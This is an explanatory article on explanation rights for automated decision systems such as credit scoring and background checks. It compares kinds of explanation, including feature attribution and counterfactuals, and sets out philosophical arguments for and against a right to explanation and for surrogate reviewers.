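# Explanation rights and surrogate reviewers in the oversight of automated decisions

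## Automated decisions, opacity and kinds of explanation

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or produces a score or recommendation on which the decision largely rests. Banks use such systems to decide who gets a loan, employers use them to sift job applications, and public agencies use them to check benefit claims. Legal definitions are often narrower and leave out systems that merely advise a human. People who are refused often cannot tell why, or whether the decision was right. An explanation right is a moral or legal claim to be told how or why a decision was made. The idea is older than the current technology. The United States has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. A less familiar idea, which developed alongside it, is that most people will never have the training or time to check a complex system, so somebody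 else should be able to check it for them.

The affected person is the person the system makes a decision about. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system to decide, and the developer is the organisation that built it. Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* describes a case where these were three separate parties. In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a model for rating teachers, to improve its schools. The city was the deployer and used the ratings when deciding whom to fire. The developer was a research firm, Mathematica Policy Research. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. Sarah Bax, who taught mathematics there, asked how the city could justify rating people by a measure it could not explain. She was asking for both an explanation and a justification, which need different answers.

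### Where opacity comes from

A system is intelligible to an audience that can understand it well enough to check or challenge a decision; otherwise, it is opaque to that audience. The philosopher Paul Humphreys likewise defined opacity in 2009 as relative to a particular knower at a particular time, as quoted in *Deep opacity and AI* (2025). *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) points out that opacity also comes in degrees, since a person may know some but not all of the causes of an outcome.

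A system can be opaque because of deliberate secrecy, lack of technical skill or complexity. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, adapt this list from the researcher Jenna Burrell. Even a system's existence can be secret. Many firms that score consumers sell the scores to other businesses, and the consumers never hear of them. More often, people know that a system exists but not how it works, because the organization using it wants to protect an investment or stop applicants from gaming the result. Such secrecy is not unique to software, since a loan officer can also withhold her reasons.

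Disclosing how a system works helps only people who can understand what is disclosed. Source code means little to someone without training in programming, and Selbst and Barocas note that even some training may not be enough.

Some systems are too complex even for experts to follow. Selbst and Barocas call a system inscrutable when its rules are so numerous and entangled that nobody can follow them in practice. Their test is whether a person can work out in their head what the system would do with a given set of inputs. That is easy when there are only a few inputs and the score moves in a consistent direction with each one, without sudden jumps, but it quickly becomes hopeless as complexity grows. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from three facts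 about each student, and it already had 941 adjustable weights. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that a specialist may understand how such a network operates and still be unable to trace it because of its size.

Selbst and Barocas then distinguish rules that nobody can state from "nonintuitive" rules, which can be stated but make no sense to people. They quote a real credit-scoring table that the legal scholar Winnie Taylor described in 1980. Applicants who had lived at their address for less than six months got 39 points. Those who had stayed between six months and about a year and a half got 30, and those who had stayed between a year and a half and about three and a half years got 27. The score did not return to 39 before seven and a half years. There may be a sound statistical reason why someone who moved in five months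 ago would be a better risk than someone who has been settled for three years, but the table does not include it.

Sometimes an expert can explain why a model has a surprising rule. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a model for predicting complications from pneumonia associated asthma with a lower risk of death. Asthma patients watched their breathing, came to hospital sooner and got more intensive treatment, so it would have been dangerous to treat them as low-risk. Selbst and Barocas ask what would have happened if the unexpected factor had been skin cancer instead. Even a specialist could not have explained the association, or said from the rule alone whether to trust it. People need a usable description of an inscrutable system's rules, but when the rules are nonintuitive, they need to know why the rules are as they are, which a better description will not tell them.

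### One refusal, explained in several ways

Suppose a lender scores applicants with this formula and refuses anyone below 500:

Score = 300 + 100 × monthly income in thousands of euros − 50 × missed payments

An applicant earns 2,200 euros a month, and her file shows one missed payment. Her score is 300 + 220 − 50 = 470, and the lender turns her down.

The formula and the cut-off together are a rule-level explanation, which describes how the system decides in general. Selbst and Barocas call this kind of explanation logic-based. The applicant can use it to calculate her own score and anyone else's. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) observe that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, which is true here, though few real systems are this short.

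A case-level explanation describes how the system reached one particular decision. An argument that people are owed one kind of explanation does not automatically show that they are owed the other. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg distinguish the two kinds and reject a right to either in most cases.

Feature attribution is a case-level method. It divides a score among the inputs and shows how much each raised or lowered it. For a formula that only adds and subtracts, and on the assumption that the inputs vary independently, Lundberg and Lee's recipe is to multiply each input's weight by the gap between the applicant's value and the average value. The result depends on whose average the lender takes. With invented but plausible averages, the refusal looks like this:

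| Comparison group | Average income (thousands of euros) | Average missed payments | Average score | Effect of her income | Effect of her missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 2.8 | 0.4 | 560 | −60 | −30 |
| Applicants who only just passed | 2.3 | 0.5 | 505 | −10 | −25 |

Both rows add up to 470. Her low income counted most against her when she was compared with applicants in general, but the missed payment counted most when she was compared with those who were only just approved. Lenders face this choice of comparison group in practice. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that the official guidance on US credit notices suggests either group as a basis for picking the main reasons for a refusal.

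In more complex models the inputs interact, so the effect of one depends on which others have already been added. Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, averages an input's effect over every possible order of adding the inputs. They proved that only one way of dividing the score meets three conditions, including that the parts sum to the actual score and that an input whose influence grows does not get a smaller share. But the proof takes the point of comparison as given, so someone still has to choose it.

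A counterfactual explanation states what change in the person's data would have changed the outcome. Wachter and colleagues, who argued for using such explanations in data protection law, give the example of someone who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. The applicant with 470 points has two simple counterfactuals. She would have scored exactly 500 and passed if her income had been 2,500 euros, and she would have scored 520 if she had missed no payments.

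Ideally, on Wachter and colleagues' account, a counterfactual describes the "closest possible world", meaning the smallest alteration to the data that produces the other result. For a complex model a computer has to search for it, by finding the altered data x′ that minimise

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the person's real data, f(x′) is the score the system would give the altered data, y′ is the score needed, and d measures how far the altered data lie from the real ones. The program raises λ until the new score is close enough to the target. The applicant need not understand anything of the model's interior, and the deployer need not disclose it.

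Which counterfactual is nearest depends on how d compares changes in different items, such as 300 euros a month and one missed payment. Wachter and colleagues propose dividing each change by how much that item typically varies in the data, so that 300 euros is a small step where incomes differ widely and a large one where they cluster. In their law-school data, one student with a grade average of 2.7 and an entrance-exam score of 18.3 had a below-average prediction. Without adjusting for the spread of each item, the nearest counterfactual with an average prediction had an exam score of 20.6 and a grade average of 8.4, which is far off the scale. With the adjustment, it had an exam score of 34.1 and a grade average of 2.9. They recommend giving people several counterfactuals, since the nearest may be useless to the person who receives it. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*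 (2026) still starts from the closest alternative input with a different outcome, though it goes on to distinguish several types.

The explanations so far have all been causal, describing what produced the score of 470. A normative explanation gives the reasons that are supposed to justify a rule or decision. The lender might argue that borrowers who have missed payments default more often, that lending to people who score below 500 would cost it more than it could recover, and that it is fair to judge people by how they have handled debt. The applicant can dispute any of this. She might accept that missed payments matter but still think 50 points is too much for a single one. Vredenburgh argues that people need normative explanations to hold a decision-maker to account, because a layperson who learns only that some factor counted against her can rarely see what is wrong with using it.

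### A true explanation of a wrong decision

Now suppose the missed payment belongs to someone with the same name, and a credit bureau put it in the applicant's file by mistake. She has never missed a payment, so her score should be 520, and under the lender's rule she should have the loan.

Every causal explanation above is still true of the system. The lender does use that formula, the payment recorded as missed did lower her score, and she would have passed without it. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactuals describe what the decision-maker believes, and that the belief "need not reflect reality". The normative explanation, however, fails in her case. The general case for counting missed payments still holds, but it gives no reason to refuse a woman who missed none.

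Her chance of finding the mistake depends on which true statement the lender sends her. If the lender mentions the missed payment, she can protest at once. If it mentions only that another 300 euros a month would have been enough, she may look for better-paid work while the error stays in her file. The bare formula would serve her fairly well, since she could enter her own figures, get 520 and conclude that the lender must have something wrong about her. Selbst and Barocas regard such cases as rare. They note that Wachter and colleagues use a counterfactual to contest a decision in only one example, which depends on inaccurate or missing data, and concede that a challenge will probably require some understanding of the system's logic.

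In an Australian case that Vredenburgh describes, the fault lay in the rule itself. The government used software to detect overpaid welfare benefits, and the software spread each person's yearly income evenly across the year. Many claimants had seasonal or precarious work, so it assigned them earnings in fortnights when they had little or none and issued debt notices on that basis. Once campaigners had publicised the general method, people could correct mistaken debts without a detailed account of their own case.

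### Surrogate reviewers and stand-in models

With the right letter, the applicant can discover the error in her own case, but she would need to look at many other people's files to learn whether the credit bureau routinely confuses people with the same name, or whether 50 points is out of proportion to the risk. A surrogate reviewer is a person or body outside the deployer, such as an advocate, auditor or regulator, that examines a decision or a system on behalf of those affected. A regulator's statistician with the code and ten thousand past decisions may understand a system that an applicant with a one-page letter cannot, because the statistician has more training, time and access. Applicants and reviewers also need to know different things. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) draws a similar distinction for a loan-risk system, between the bank teller, who must know in what format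 to enter a date of birth, and the lawyers and regulators who examine the system.

A lender's employee who checks each score before the letter goes out is not a surrogate reviewer, however conscientious. She answers to the deployer, typically sees one output at a time, and may know no more about the formula than the applicant does. Welfare caseworkers come closer to being surrogate reviewers. Vredenburgh notes that they explain refusals to claimants and sometimes help them get what they are entitled to. But a caseworker employed by the agency is still part of the deployer.

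Technical papers use the word "surrogate" in an unrelated sense, for a stand-in model, which is a simpler model fitted to imitate a complex one. *midr* (2025), a paper on software for interpreting opaque models, describes the method LIME as building a "local surrogate model" from predictions in the vicinity of a single case. If the lender used a neural network in place of its formula, LIME would generate made-up applicants resembling the real one, record the network's scores for them and fit a short weighted sum to the results. Wachter and colleagues warn that such an imitation can be accurate for the case at hand but arbitrarily bad for other inputs. A surrogate reviewer may well use a stand-in model, but will then have to establish how closely it matches the system that is refusing people.

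## The moral case for a right to explanation, and the case against it

The refused applicant has every reason to want an explanation. It does not follow that the lender must give her one, because a duty to explain takes time and money and may force the lender to change how it decides. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh borrows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of rights, on which a right limits what an institution may choose to do, because people would suffer unacceptable results if it could do as it liked. The limit must protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat. It must also protect that interest better than the alternatives would, at a cost that nobody could reasonably reject. Her argument has four premises:

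1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy within institutions they cannot avoid.
2. Opaque decisions threaten that interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than other measures do, including bare evidence of wrongdoing.
4. Deployers can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.

The critics discussed below concentrate on the last two.

### Informed self-advocacy

Vredenburgh opens with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which police arrest Josef K. on his thirtieth birthday and he dies on the eve of his thirty-first without learning the charge. He could not have avoided trouble by obeying a rule he did not know, and he cannot clear himself without knowing what he is accused of. Vredenburgh thinks opaque bureaucracies wrong people in much the same way as opaque software does, and the right to explanation she defends covers both.

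Josef K. lacks informed self-advocacy, Vredenburgh's term for a person's ability to represent their interests to an institution, plan around its rules and correct its mistakes. She divides it into representation, agency and accountability.

Representation means having some influence on the rules. In late 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked the public to comment on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the requirement that internet providers treat all traffic equally. Without background, most people would not know what was at stake. American agencies therefore publish their reasons along with a proposed rule. These reasons are a normative explanation, which people can test against their own interests.

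Agency means acting within the existing rules to get what one wants, and Vredenburgh thinks a causal explanation serves it better. She means generalisations about what tends to produce the result the institution cares about, such as repaying a loan, together with the rules that determine which of those factors count, rather than the counterfactuals that Wachter and colleagues recommend. The difference matters when a rule relies on a proxy. If a ranking of universities counts recreational facilities as a sign of student welfare, a university that knows only the formula may build a swimming pool and leave its students no better off.

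Accountability means correcting mistakes and unfairness after a decision. It again calls for a normative explanation, in this case of why the rule was appropriate and why it applied to this person. Agency also depends on accountability, since people have little reason to spend years qualifying for something if an error can undo their work and nobody will correct it.

Vredenburgh considers the interest weighty because people need these abilities in institutions where those at the top set the rules and can penalise those below, but have an imperfect knowledge of what they need. People can't simply leave, because the institution can coerce them or controls something they can hardly do without, such as work. Punishment under such conditions is legitimate only if people could have known how to avoid it, and a competition for jobs is fair only if the candidates are about equally able to find out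 what the employer wants. Software adds to an old threat, for instance when some work platforms automatically remove workers whose calculated ratings fall below a certain level.

### Kyle Behm and the value of evidence

In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs he was qualified for. Each application included a personality test, and all the employers turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier, but no employer had complained about his behaviour since. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles such cases.

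The story looks like a counterexample to the third premise, since nobody explained anything to Behm and a friend's tip was enough to start a complaint. Such evidence is also easier to produce than explanations, and audits can supply it in bulk. Vredenburgh replies by imagining applicants like Behm whose fathers are not lawyers. She thinks most of them would have heard the word "red" and done nothing, because they would not have seen what might be wrong with the test.

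The imaginary Kyles lack both an explanation and a lawyer in the family, though, so the example does not show which matters more. Vredenburgh partly accepts this, since she would also give people free experts and advocates. She also says the case does not show that employers must explain most hiring decisions, because protection against discrimination may be special. Her better example is the use of credit scores in hiring. Some employers use them to judge trustworthiness, though they are a doubtful measure of it. An applicant who learned only that her credit score had counted against her would not know what the employer was using it to judge, so she could not object that it was a poor measure.

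### Keeping the cost tolerable

In a 2020 interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Vredenburgh compared a right to explanation with a right to healthcare, saying that society could justify not providing it only if the burden of doing so were very high. She limits that burden by requiring deployers to give only a high-level description of the relevant rules and the reasons for them, rather than a personalised account of everything that went into one decision. A deployer can keep its complex system and describe it in simpler terms, even if the description is only roughly true.

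Vredenburgh cites deployers' existing duties as evidence that they can afford to provide explanations. British guidance on workplace discipline calls for clear rules and a record of the reasons for any action, and American lenders must give the principal reasons for refusing credit. This evidence is indirect, because a legal duty can remain in force for decades even if it is expensive or poorly performed.

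A deployer's obligations also depend on the kind of decision it is making. If the stakes are low, there is no right to explanation. If they are high and the institution is imposing harms or distributing things people are entitled to, the right rules out opaque procedures that leave people no chance to learn how to comply. When the institution is distributing benefits, such as jobs, more abstract explanations are enough, provided the candidates are equally well placed to use them. Vredenburgh adds that people need less personal detail when lenders use several different scoring models, because a bad score from one model then leads to fewer rejections.

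### Autonomy and two background checks

Vredenburgh's argument depends on people being able to use explanations, so someone who can do nothing with an explanation seems to have a weaker claim to it, or none. The philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham start from autonomy, a person's ability to live by her own values, and reach a broader conclusion. They build their argument around two background checks.

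Catherine Taylor of Arkansas applied for a job at the Red Cross. She learned from the rejection letter that her background report included a charge of intending to make and sell methamphetamine. The charge was against a different Catherine Taylor, in Illinois. ChoicePoint had produced the report by searching bulk data for an "instant" result. It had the Arkansas woman's address and Social Security number, which would have distinguished the two women, but the instant product did not use them. The company said it could not alter its sources, so its next instant report would repeat the mistake. Taylor later found at least ten other companies with false reports about her. One of them, Tenant Tracker, ran a check on her for federal housing assistance and added charges against a Chantel Taylor in Florida.

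Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail to live with her after an accident in July 2015 left him unable to speak, walk or care for himself. Her apartment complex had to screen him first, and it used CoreLogic's screening product, CrimSAFE. A CrimSAFE report shows whether a person has disqualifying records, but not the date, nature or outcome of any charge. Mikhail's report showed disqualifying records, and the manager turned him away. Mikhail had no convictions, and the report was based on old charges that had been withdrawn.

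Rubel, Castro and Pham distinguish two things that information does for people like these. It supports practical agency, which is the ability to carry out one's plans and act on one's values. Under their principle of informed practical agency, a person has a claim to information about a decision system if:

- the information would advance her practical agency;
- it would do so because the system has restricted that agency;
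- the system's effects bear heavily on significant parts of her life; and
- the information would allow her to correct or mitigate those effects.

The claim to an explanation is stronger if the system purports to judge people on things they are responsible for, and if it makes errors. Good enough reasons on the other side can still override the claim.

Catherine Taylor meets every condition. She lost work and nearly lost housing because of reports that were supposed to describe her own conduct and were wrong. Once she knows that instant searches confuse people with similar names, she can warn an employer beforehand, ask for a more careful search or supply an accurate report. The three philosophers add a principle of informational control, which gives her a claim to have the false entries corrected. Without it, she could know why each company's report was wrong and still lose the next job.

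Carmen Arroyo's case is harder. When the manager refused her son, she had less to go on than Catherine Taylor, who at least knew the accusation. Arroyo learned the basis of the report too late to do anything useful with it, so the last condition isn't met. The three philosophers therefore turn to cognitive agency, the ability to understand important parts of one's life and decide what to think about them. Under the corresponding principle, a person has a claim to information about any decision system that affects a significant part of her life, whether or not she can act on that information. Again, the claim is stronger if the system purports to judge people on things for which they are responsible. In support, they cite the philosopher Thomas Hill's argument that even a kind lie can wrong someone because it stops her from seeing her own situation as it is, and withholding the facts can do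 the same.

The cognitive principle has fewer conditions, but it is easier to satisfy. Arroyo would need to know the morally important facts, such as that an automated check had decided the matter and took no account of her son's condition, but not how CrimSAFE works technically. Rubel, Castro and Pham reason similarly about Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced with the help of COMPAS, a proprietary risk score. They think the court respected his cognitive agency by giving its own reasons for the sentence, although he still had a plausible practical claim to know whether the data behind the score were accurate.

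The three philosophers limit these claims to decisions that affect a significant part of life, since automated systems now affect almost everything and the claims could otherwise multiply without end. A music recommendation does not qualify, and they think insurance premiums and air fares are borderline. They also reply to the objection that most people would never use the information. Few patients refuse treatment after hearing the risks, they argue, yet doctors must still describe them. The comparison works better for practical agency than for cognitive agency, because a patient who hears the risks can still refuse, whereas Arroyo could learn everything and her son still could not live in her apartment. Reasonable people will disagree about whether understanding alone is worth burdening a company for, but Vredenburgh's argument does not depend on it.

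A third argument rests on trust. Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, observe that people who agree to the use of their data cannot foresee everything a company will do with it. They therefore treat consent as an incomplete transaction, in which the company assures people that it will deserve their trust later. Honouring that assurance includes explaining afterwards what it did. The argument fits a bank and its customers better than it fits Catherine Taylor, who had never agreed to anything with most of the companies that reported on her.

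### Would something else protect people better?

In *No right to an explanation* (2025), Karlan and Kugelberg argue that most of what people want from explanations is better protected in other ways. They consider a right to have a specific bureaucratic decision explained, a right to an account of a whole system, and a right grounded in public reason, the idea that power needs a justification its subjects can accept. They argue that each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy or a poor means to its end. The case of the applicant with somebody else's missed payment shows the appeal of this view. If the lender rechecked the file of everyone who complained, it would find the error whether or not it had explained the refusal. Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support something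 as weighty as a right.

The applicant, however, does not know that hers is one of the rare cases. A refusal alone gives her no particular reason to complain, and Vredenburgh points out that an appeals process has no effect if people cannot tell whether to use it. A lender that wants appeals to catch the rare mistakes has to explain its decision to everyone it refuses. How much their rarity matters then depends on what the explanations cost. If each costs a few pence, correcting a handful of errors could justify sending thousands of explanations, but it would not justify rebuilding a system.

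Karlan and Kugelberg also object that defenders of explanation rights demand more justification for automated decisions than they do in similar areas of social and scientific policy. This objection has little force against Vredenburgh, whose right applies to Josef K.'s court as much as to a credit model. It is more serious for anyone who wants a right that applies only to decisions made by computers.

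### Can outcomes replace explanations?

Elanor Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can supply the explanations that the moral arguments require. She thinks an explanation of a decision identifies a difference maker, a factor without which the decision would have gone the other way. The right factor to mention depends on what the person wants to know. Suppose a mortgage lender tells an applicant that her lack of long-term loan history made the difference. That may be enough if she wants to improve her chances next time. But to judge whether the refusal was fair, she needs to know why loan history counts. It might be a sign of responsible borrowing, or merely of wealth.

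Elanor Taylor argues that complex systems may not reliably reveal which factors made a difference to their decisions. The difficulty is deeper when people want reasons, because software has none. Even if these problems could be solved, deployers would have to disclose far more than anyone ever asked of bank managers or actuaries. She therefore denies both that explanations can provide the intended protection and that the burden of providing them is clearly tolerable. She would instead judge systems by their results. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is reason enough to act, however the system works internally. She admits that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect fairness and individual autonomy.

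The point about reasons does not apply directly to Vredenburgh, who asks only for the considerations that justify a decision, not the motives behind it. The lender's managers can say why they think loan history is fair to count, even if the model cannot supply a reason. Elanor Taylor anticipates something like this and replies that companies usually hide their reasons too. But a right to explanation would require them to stop, so their secrecy is hardly an argument against it. Her objection is stronger when a system has found its own rules in past data, because nobody chose loan history and the managers may be able to say only that it predicts default.

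Other writers judge systems by their outcomes and argue that an accurate one is acceptable even if nobody can explain it. Buijsman (2026) sets out their case before answering it in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*. Alex London points out that doctors have long relied on treatments without knowing why they work, and that choosing a less accurate system because it is explainable would leave some patients undiagnosed. Maya Krishnan argues that the distribution of outcomes is enough to detect discrimination.

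Buijsman replies that an accurate system does not guarantee accurate decisions, because a human usually makes the final decision in serious matters. Schemmer and colleagues asked people whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Participants got 55.5% right without help and 53.9% with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases. People can also trust a system too much. Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job candidates, and those with an 85% accurate assistant did worse overall than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they made less effort.

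These results show that accuracy is not enough, but they do not show that explanations would help. Buijsman acknowledges that in most experiments standard feature attributions and counterfactuals have made little or no difference to how well people use a system's advice. He relies on a few studies in which people followed bad advice less often when given explanations designed for the particular task. All of this evidence concerns what the recruiter needs to know, not what the candidate needs to know. For the candidate, he argues that contesting a decision can require an explanation. Someone who accepts the facts in her file but disputes what the deployer concluded from them has to know the reasoning, and performance statistics will not supply it. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still produced better results after all these difficulties, the argument from outcomes would favour using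 it.

### Criteria that nobody can state in advance

Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) accept that people have an interest in self-advocacy but deny that it can support a general right to explanation. An explanation helps a person defend herself only if it is reliable, so that it tracks the truth about the decision, and verifiable, so that somebody else can check it. They argue that both qualities conflict with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where the decision-maker has to discover the right criteria and cannot stipulate them beforehand. The conflict arises for human judges and, in a parallel form, for AI systems.

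A firm hiring a designer, for example, may not know exactly what makes a good one and may find out partly by looking at portfolios. If it must give every rejected candidate an explanation that an outsider can verify, it will be tempted to rely on things an outsider can count, such as years of experience, and it will hire worse designers. If it keeps using its judgement and writes up reasons later, those may not be its actual reasons. Cordasco and Véliz conclude that self-advocacy alone cannot justify a demand for detailed explanations, because the demand would systematically make decisions worse. Where people do have a claim to a detailed explanation, it comes from legality, fairness or trust.

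This objection targets the fourth premise, and it is the hardest for Vredenburgh to answer because a critic can accept nearly everything else she says and still raise it. Some of her cases are unaffected. The law sets who qualifies for a benefit, so a welfare agency does not have to discover it, and whether Catherine Taylor of Arkansas faced a drug charge is not an open-ended question either. Vredenburgh also asks for less in hiring than in welfare, and a high-level description of the rules may not count as the detailed explanation that Cordasco and Véliz have in mind. But the rougher the description, the less reliably it tracks the truth, so she cannot escape the conflict by asking for less. It is uncertain how often the conflict arises in practice. Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear inverse relation between explainability and accuracy, although an average over many tasks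 could hide a conflict in open-ended ones.

The dispute may make little difference in Behm's case, because he complained of discrimination. Discrimination is a matter of fairness, which is one of the grounds on which Cordasco and Véliz would still require an explanation.

### An accurate system that explains nothing

Suppose a lender's system refuses 10,000 people a year without giving reasons, and 9,900 of those refusals are correct. An audit might establish the error rate, but none of the 100 people wrongly refused could tell from the refusal alone that it was a mistake. The other 9,900 also lose something, because they cannot find out what to change. Vredenburgh counts credit as an entitlement, so she would probably forbid the system.

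Now suppose that the best explainable replacement makes 200 mistakes. If none of the first system's 100 errors are ever discovered, the replacement leaves fewer people wrongly refused only if more than 100 of the people it wrongly refuses use their explanations to get the decision reversed. A critic who cares about outcomes will want evidence that this many succeed. A defender may prefer the replacement even if only 80 do, because they think people should have some control over what happens to them. The two disagree partly about the facts and partly about how many extra mistakes that control is worth.

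One can also object to the silent system without claiming a right to be told anything. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that decision-makers have duties of consideration towards the people they judge, both in what they find out and in how they act on it, and that using an opaque system sometimes violates those duties. On this view, the lender would have failed the applicant in how it made the decision, and a good letter afterwards would not repair that.

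Buijsman looks for a way to keep the accuracy of opaque software without leaving rejections unexplained. He describes a health insurer whose system automatically pays claims that score high enough. An employee assesses all other claims without any help from the system, so someone can explain every rejection. The software still decides many cases, but only in the claimant's favour. This arrangement works only if the number of favourable decisions isn't fixed. An insurer can pay every valid claim, but an employer with one vacancy rejects everyone else as soon as its software picks a candidate.

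### An unjust rule, fully explained

Suppose a landlord announces that he will refuse anyone who has ever faced a criminal charge, whatever the outcome. He tells Carmen Arroyo exactly which charges her son faced and explains that he wants to reassure the other tenants. She now knows the rule, how it applied to her son and why the landlord adopted it. The rule is still unjust, because it penalises people for unproven accusations.

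The landlord has done what Vredenburgh's right requires, which is only to give the main reasons behind a rule, whether or not those reasons are good. Vredenburgh accepts this consequence. In her view the right is one of several that have to work together, and an explanation cannot overturn a decision that can't be appealed. Rubel, Castro and Pham separately test whether people could reasonably endorse a system, and the landlord's system would presumably fail. Elanor Taylor can condemn the rule by its results without asking the landlord anything.

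Explanation still has some value here. Arroyo can see at once what is wrong with the rule, which she couldn't do when the report showed only that disqualifying records existed. Someone reviewing outcomes would have to wait until enough people had been through the system, and would look for the harms they had thought to measure. If they compared refusal rates by race and found no difference, they might approve the landlord's rule.

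### A trivial decision

*Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), a post on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW, gives two examples of decisions that need little or no explanation. When a camera records a driver going through a red light, a simple computer-generated description of the incident is enough to support the ticket. The stakes of an online application for a recreational fishing licence are so low that an explanation is more a luxury than a necessity, as long as the applicant can appeal to a person reasonably soon.

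Neither example is a strong objection to a right to explanation. The description of the red-light incident is itself a short case-level explanation. The fishing licence meets neither Vredenburgh's threshold for high stakes nor Rubel, Castro and Pham's threshold for significant parts of life. A critic might ask who decides what is trivial, since a small fine can be serious for a driver who is short of money.

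The threshold is harder to apply when decisions are repeated. Vredenburgh treats a single employer's decision about a job application as lower in stakes than a decision about credit, and each of Behm's rejections was minor on its own. Any one of those employers could have said that he was free to apply elsewhere, but he did, and every application included a personality test.

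## Why it matters that some people can understand a system when most cannot

### Vredenburgh's dilemma

An explanation is of little use to someone who cannot follow it. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh treats this as the most serious objection to her view and presents it as a dilemma. An explanation has to be true, or people will change their behaviour for nothing and challenge the wrong things. It also has to be simple enough to use. But only experts, and people who can afford to hire them, can use an accurate account of a very complex system, while a simple account may leave out whatever mattered. A deployer could tailor an explanation to each person, but it would then have to collect far more data about everyone and document every decision in detail, which Vredenburgh thinks would cost too much.

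Vredenburgh answers that people should have free experts and advocates, as well as the high-level description of the rules that she requires of deployers. She takes the idea of this description from the philosopher Kathleen Creel, who distinguishes knowing the rules that connect a system's inputs to its outputs from knowing how the code carries them out or what happened when the program ran on one person's data. Vredenburgh requires only the rules. A lender that uses a neural network could get them from a stand-in model after checking that the two models agree on new applicants.

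The free experts help with what most people will still not understand. When Indiana tried automating decisions on welfare eligibility, claimants received refusals citing "failure to cooperate". In the past they could have called a caseworker to find out which form or signature was missing. "Now they don't have anyone to call," said Vi Simpson, a state senator. Vredenburgh does not expect everyone to study welfare rules, because people have other things to do with their lives. Some also start with an advantage, since a lawyer learns at work how to deal with institutions and a plumber does not. An expert can use her knowledge of an institution to help many clients, and she can notice patterns that no single client could see. If many applicants like Kyle Behm took their rejections to the same free advocate, she might realise that a personality test was keeping them all out of work.

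Some systems may be so complex that even the best simple description is badly inaccurate, and people who rely on it will only think they understand. Vredenburgh suspects that giving people free experts can deal with most of these cases. She would not ban such systems across the board, because accurate ones can help distribute benefits fairly, but she would rule out some opaque systems that impose harms or hand out entitlements, depending on the stakes. The stakes also affect what kind of expert people should get. People most need human experts, such as legal aid lawyers in criminal cases, when a decision could harm them. When a system distributes benefits such as jobs, the free expert could be an AI system that answers questions, which would leave human experts available for appeals.

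She also asks how much self-advocacy matters in the society concerned. Where incomes are very unequal, poorer people may depend on credit to get an education, so mistakes in loan applications matter more and lenders should give more personal explanations.

This method covers what affected people can learn but doesn't specify how much the free expert has to understand. If no one understands the lender's network, the expert has the same rough summary as the applicant and cannot tell her whether it is misleading.

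### Checking on someone else's behalf

An argument about who must be able to understand a system can fill that gap:

1. A person can exercise a claim to explanation through somebody who acts for her.
2. Nobody can check a decision on another person's behalf if no human being understands the system that made it.
3. So where people have such a claim but cannot check decisions themselves, the system must be intelligible to some competent people outside the deployer.

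The people who can understand the system have to be outside the deployer, because its own staff would be checking their employer's work. There need not be many of them, as long as affected people can get their help.

Rubel, Castro and Pham support the idea that someone else can exercise the claim. Their principles do not settle who should receive the information Catherine Taylor has a claim to, and they suggest it might be her advocate, her representative or a fiduciary, meaning someone with a duty to act in her interests. When they discuss the European right not to be subject to a purely automated decision, they say that human oversight requires a system that at least some people can understand, perhaps after training. The deployer could then explain its reasons to the people affected, or at least to their surrogates. They think this matters most where a deployer has to keep its reasoning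 secret to stop people gaming it, or where the system is too complicated for the people affected to understand. They also see an advantage in requiring oversight for everyone, because a job applicant who had to ask for a human check might worry about looking like a troublemaker.

The claim that nobody can check what nobody understands is almost true by definition if understanding a system means understanding it well enough to check it. How much understanding is needed depends on the check. A reviewer who knows nothing about the network can use the applicant's file and some bank statements to discover that the missed payment in the file belongs to somebody else. Finding out whether the lender refuses people from one district more often than similar people elsewhere requires thousands of decisions. But the reviewer has to know what pattern the network has found to judge whether it is a fair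 reason to refuse anyone.

A reviewer can also have too much detail of the wrong kind. Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, imagine someone who wakes up paralysed after a car crash and asks why it happened. The investigator's report describes the forces on the wheel hub and the molecules of the bodywork. The report may be accurate, but the patient wants to know why the wheel came off a car that Ford had serviced a month earlier. Gillis and Simons propose that regulators ask a company what its decision procedure is for, what it trained the model to predict, how it chose and labelled the data, which features it included, and how staff and software interact. The company would have to give reasons for each answer. People made these choices, so they can explain them even when nobody can trace the model's calculations.

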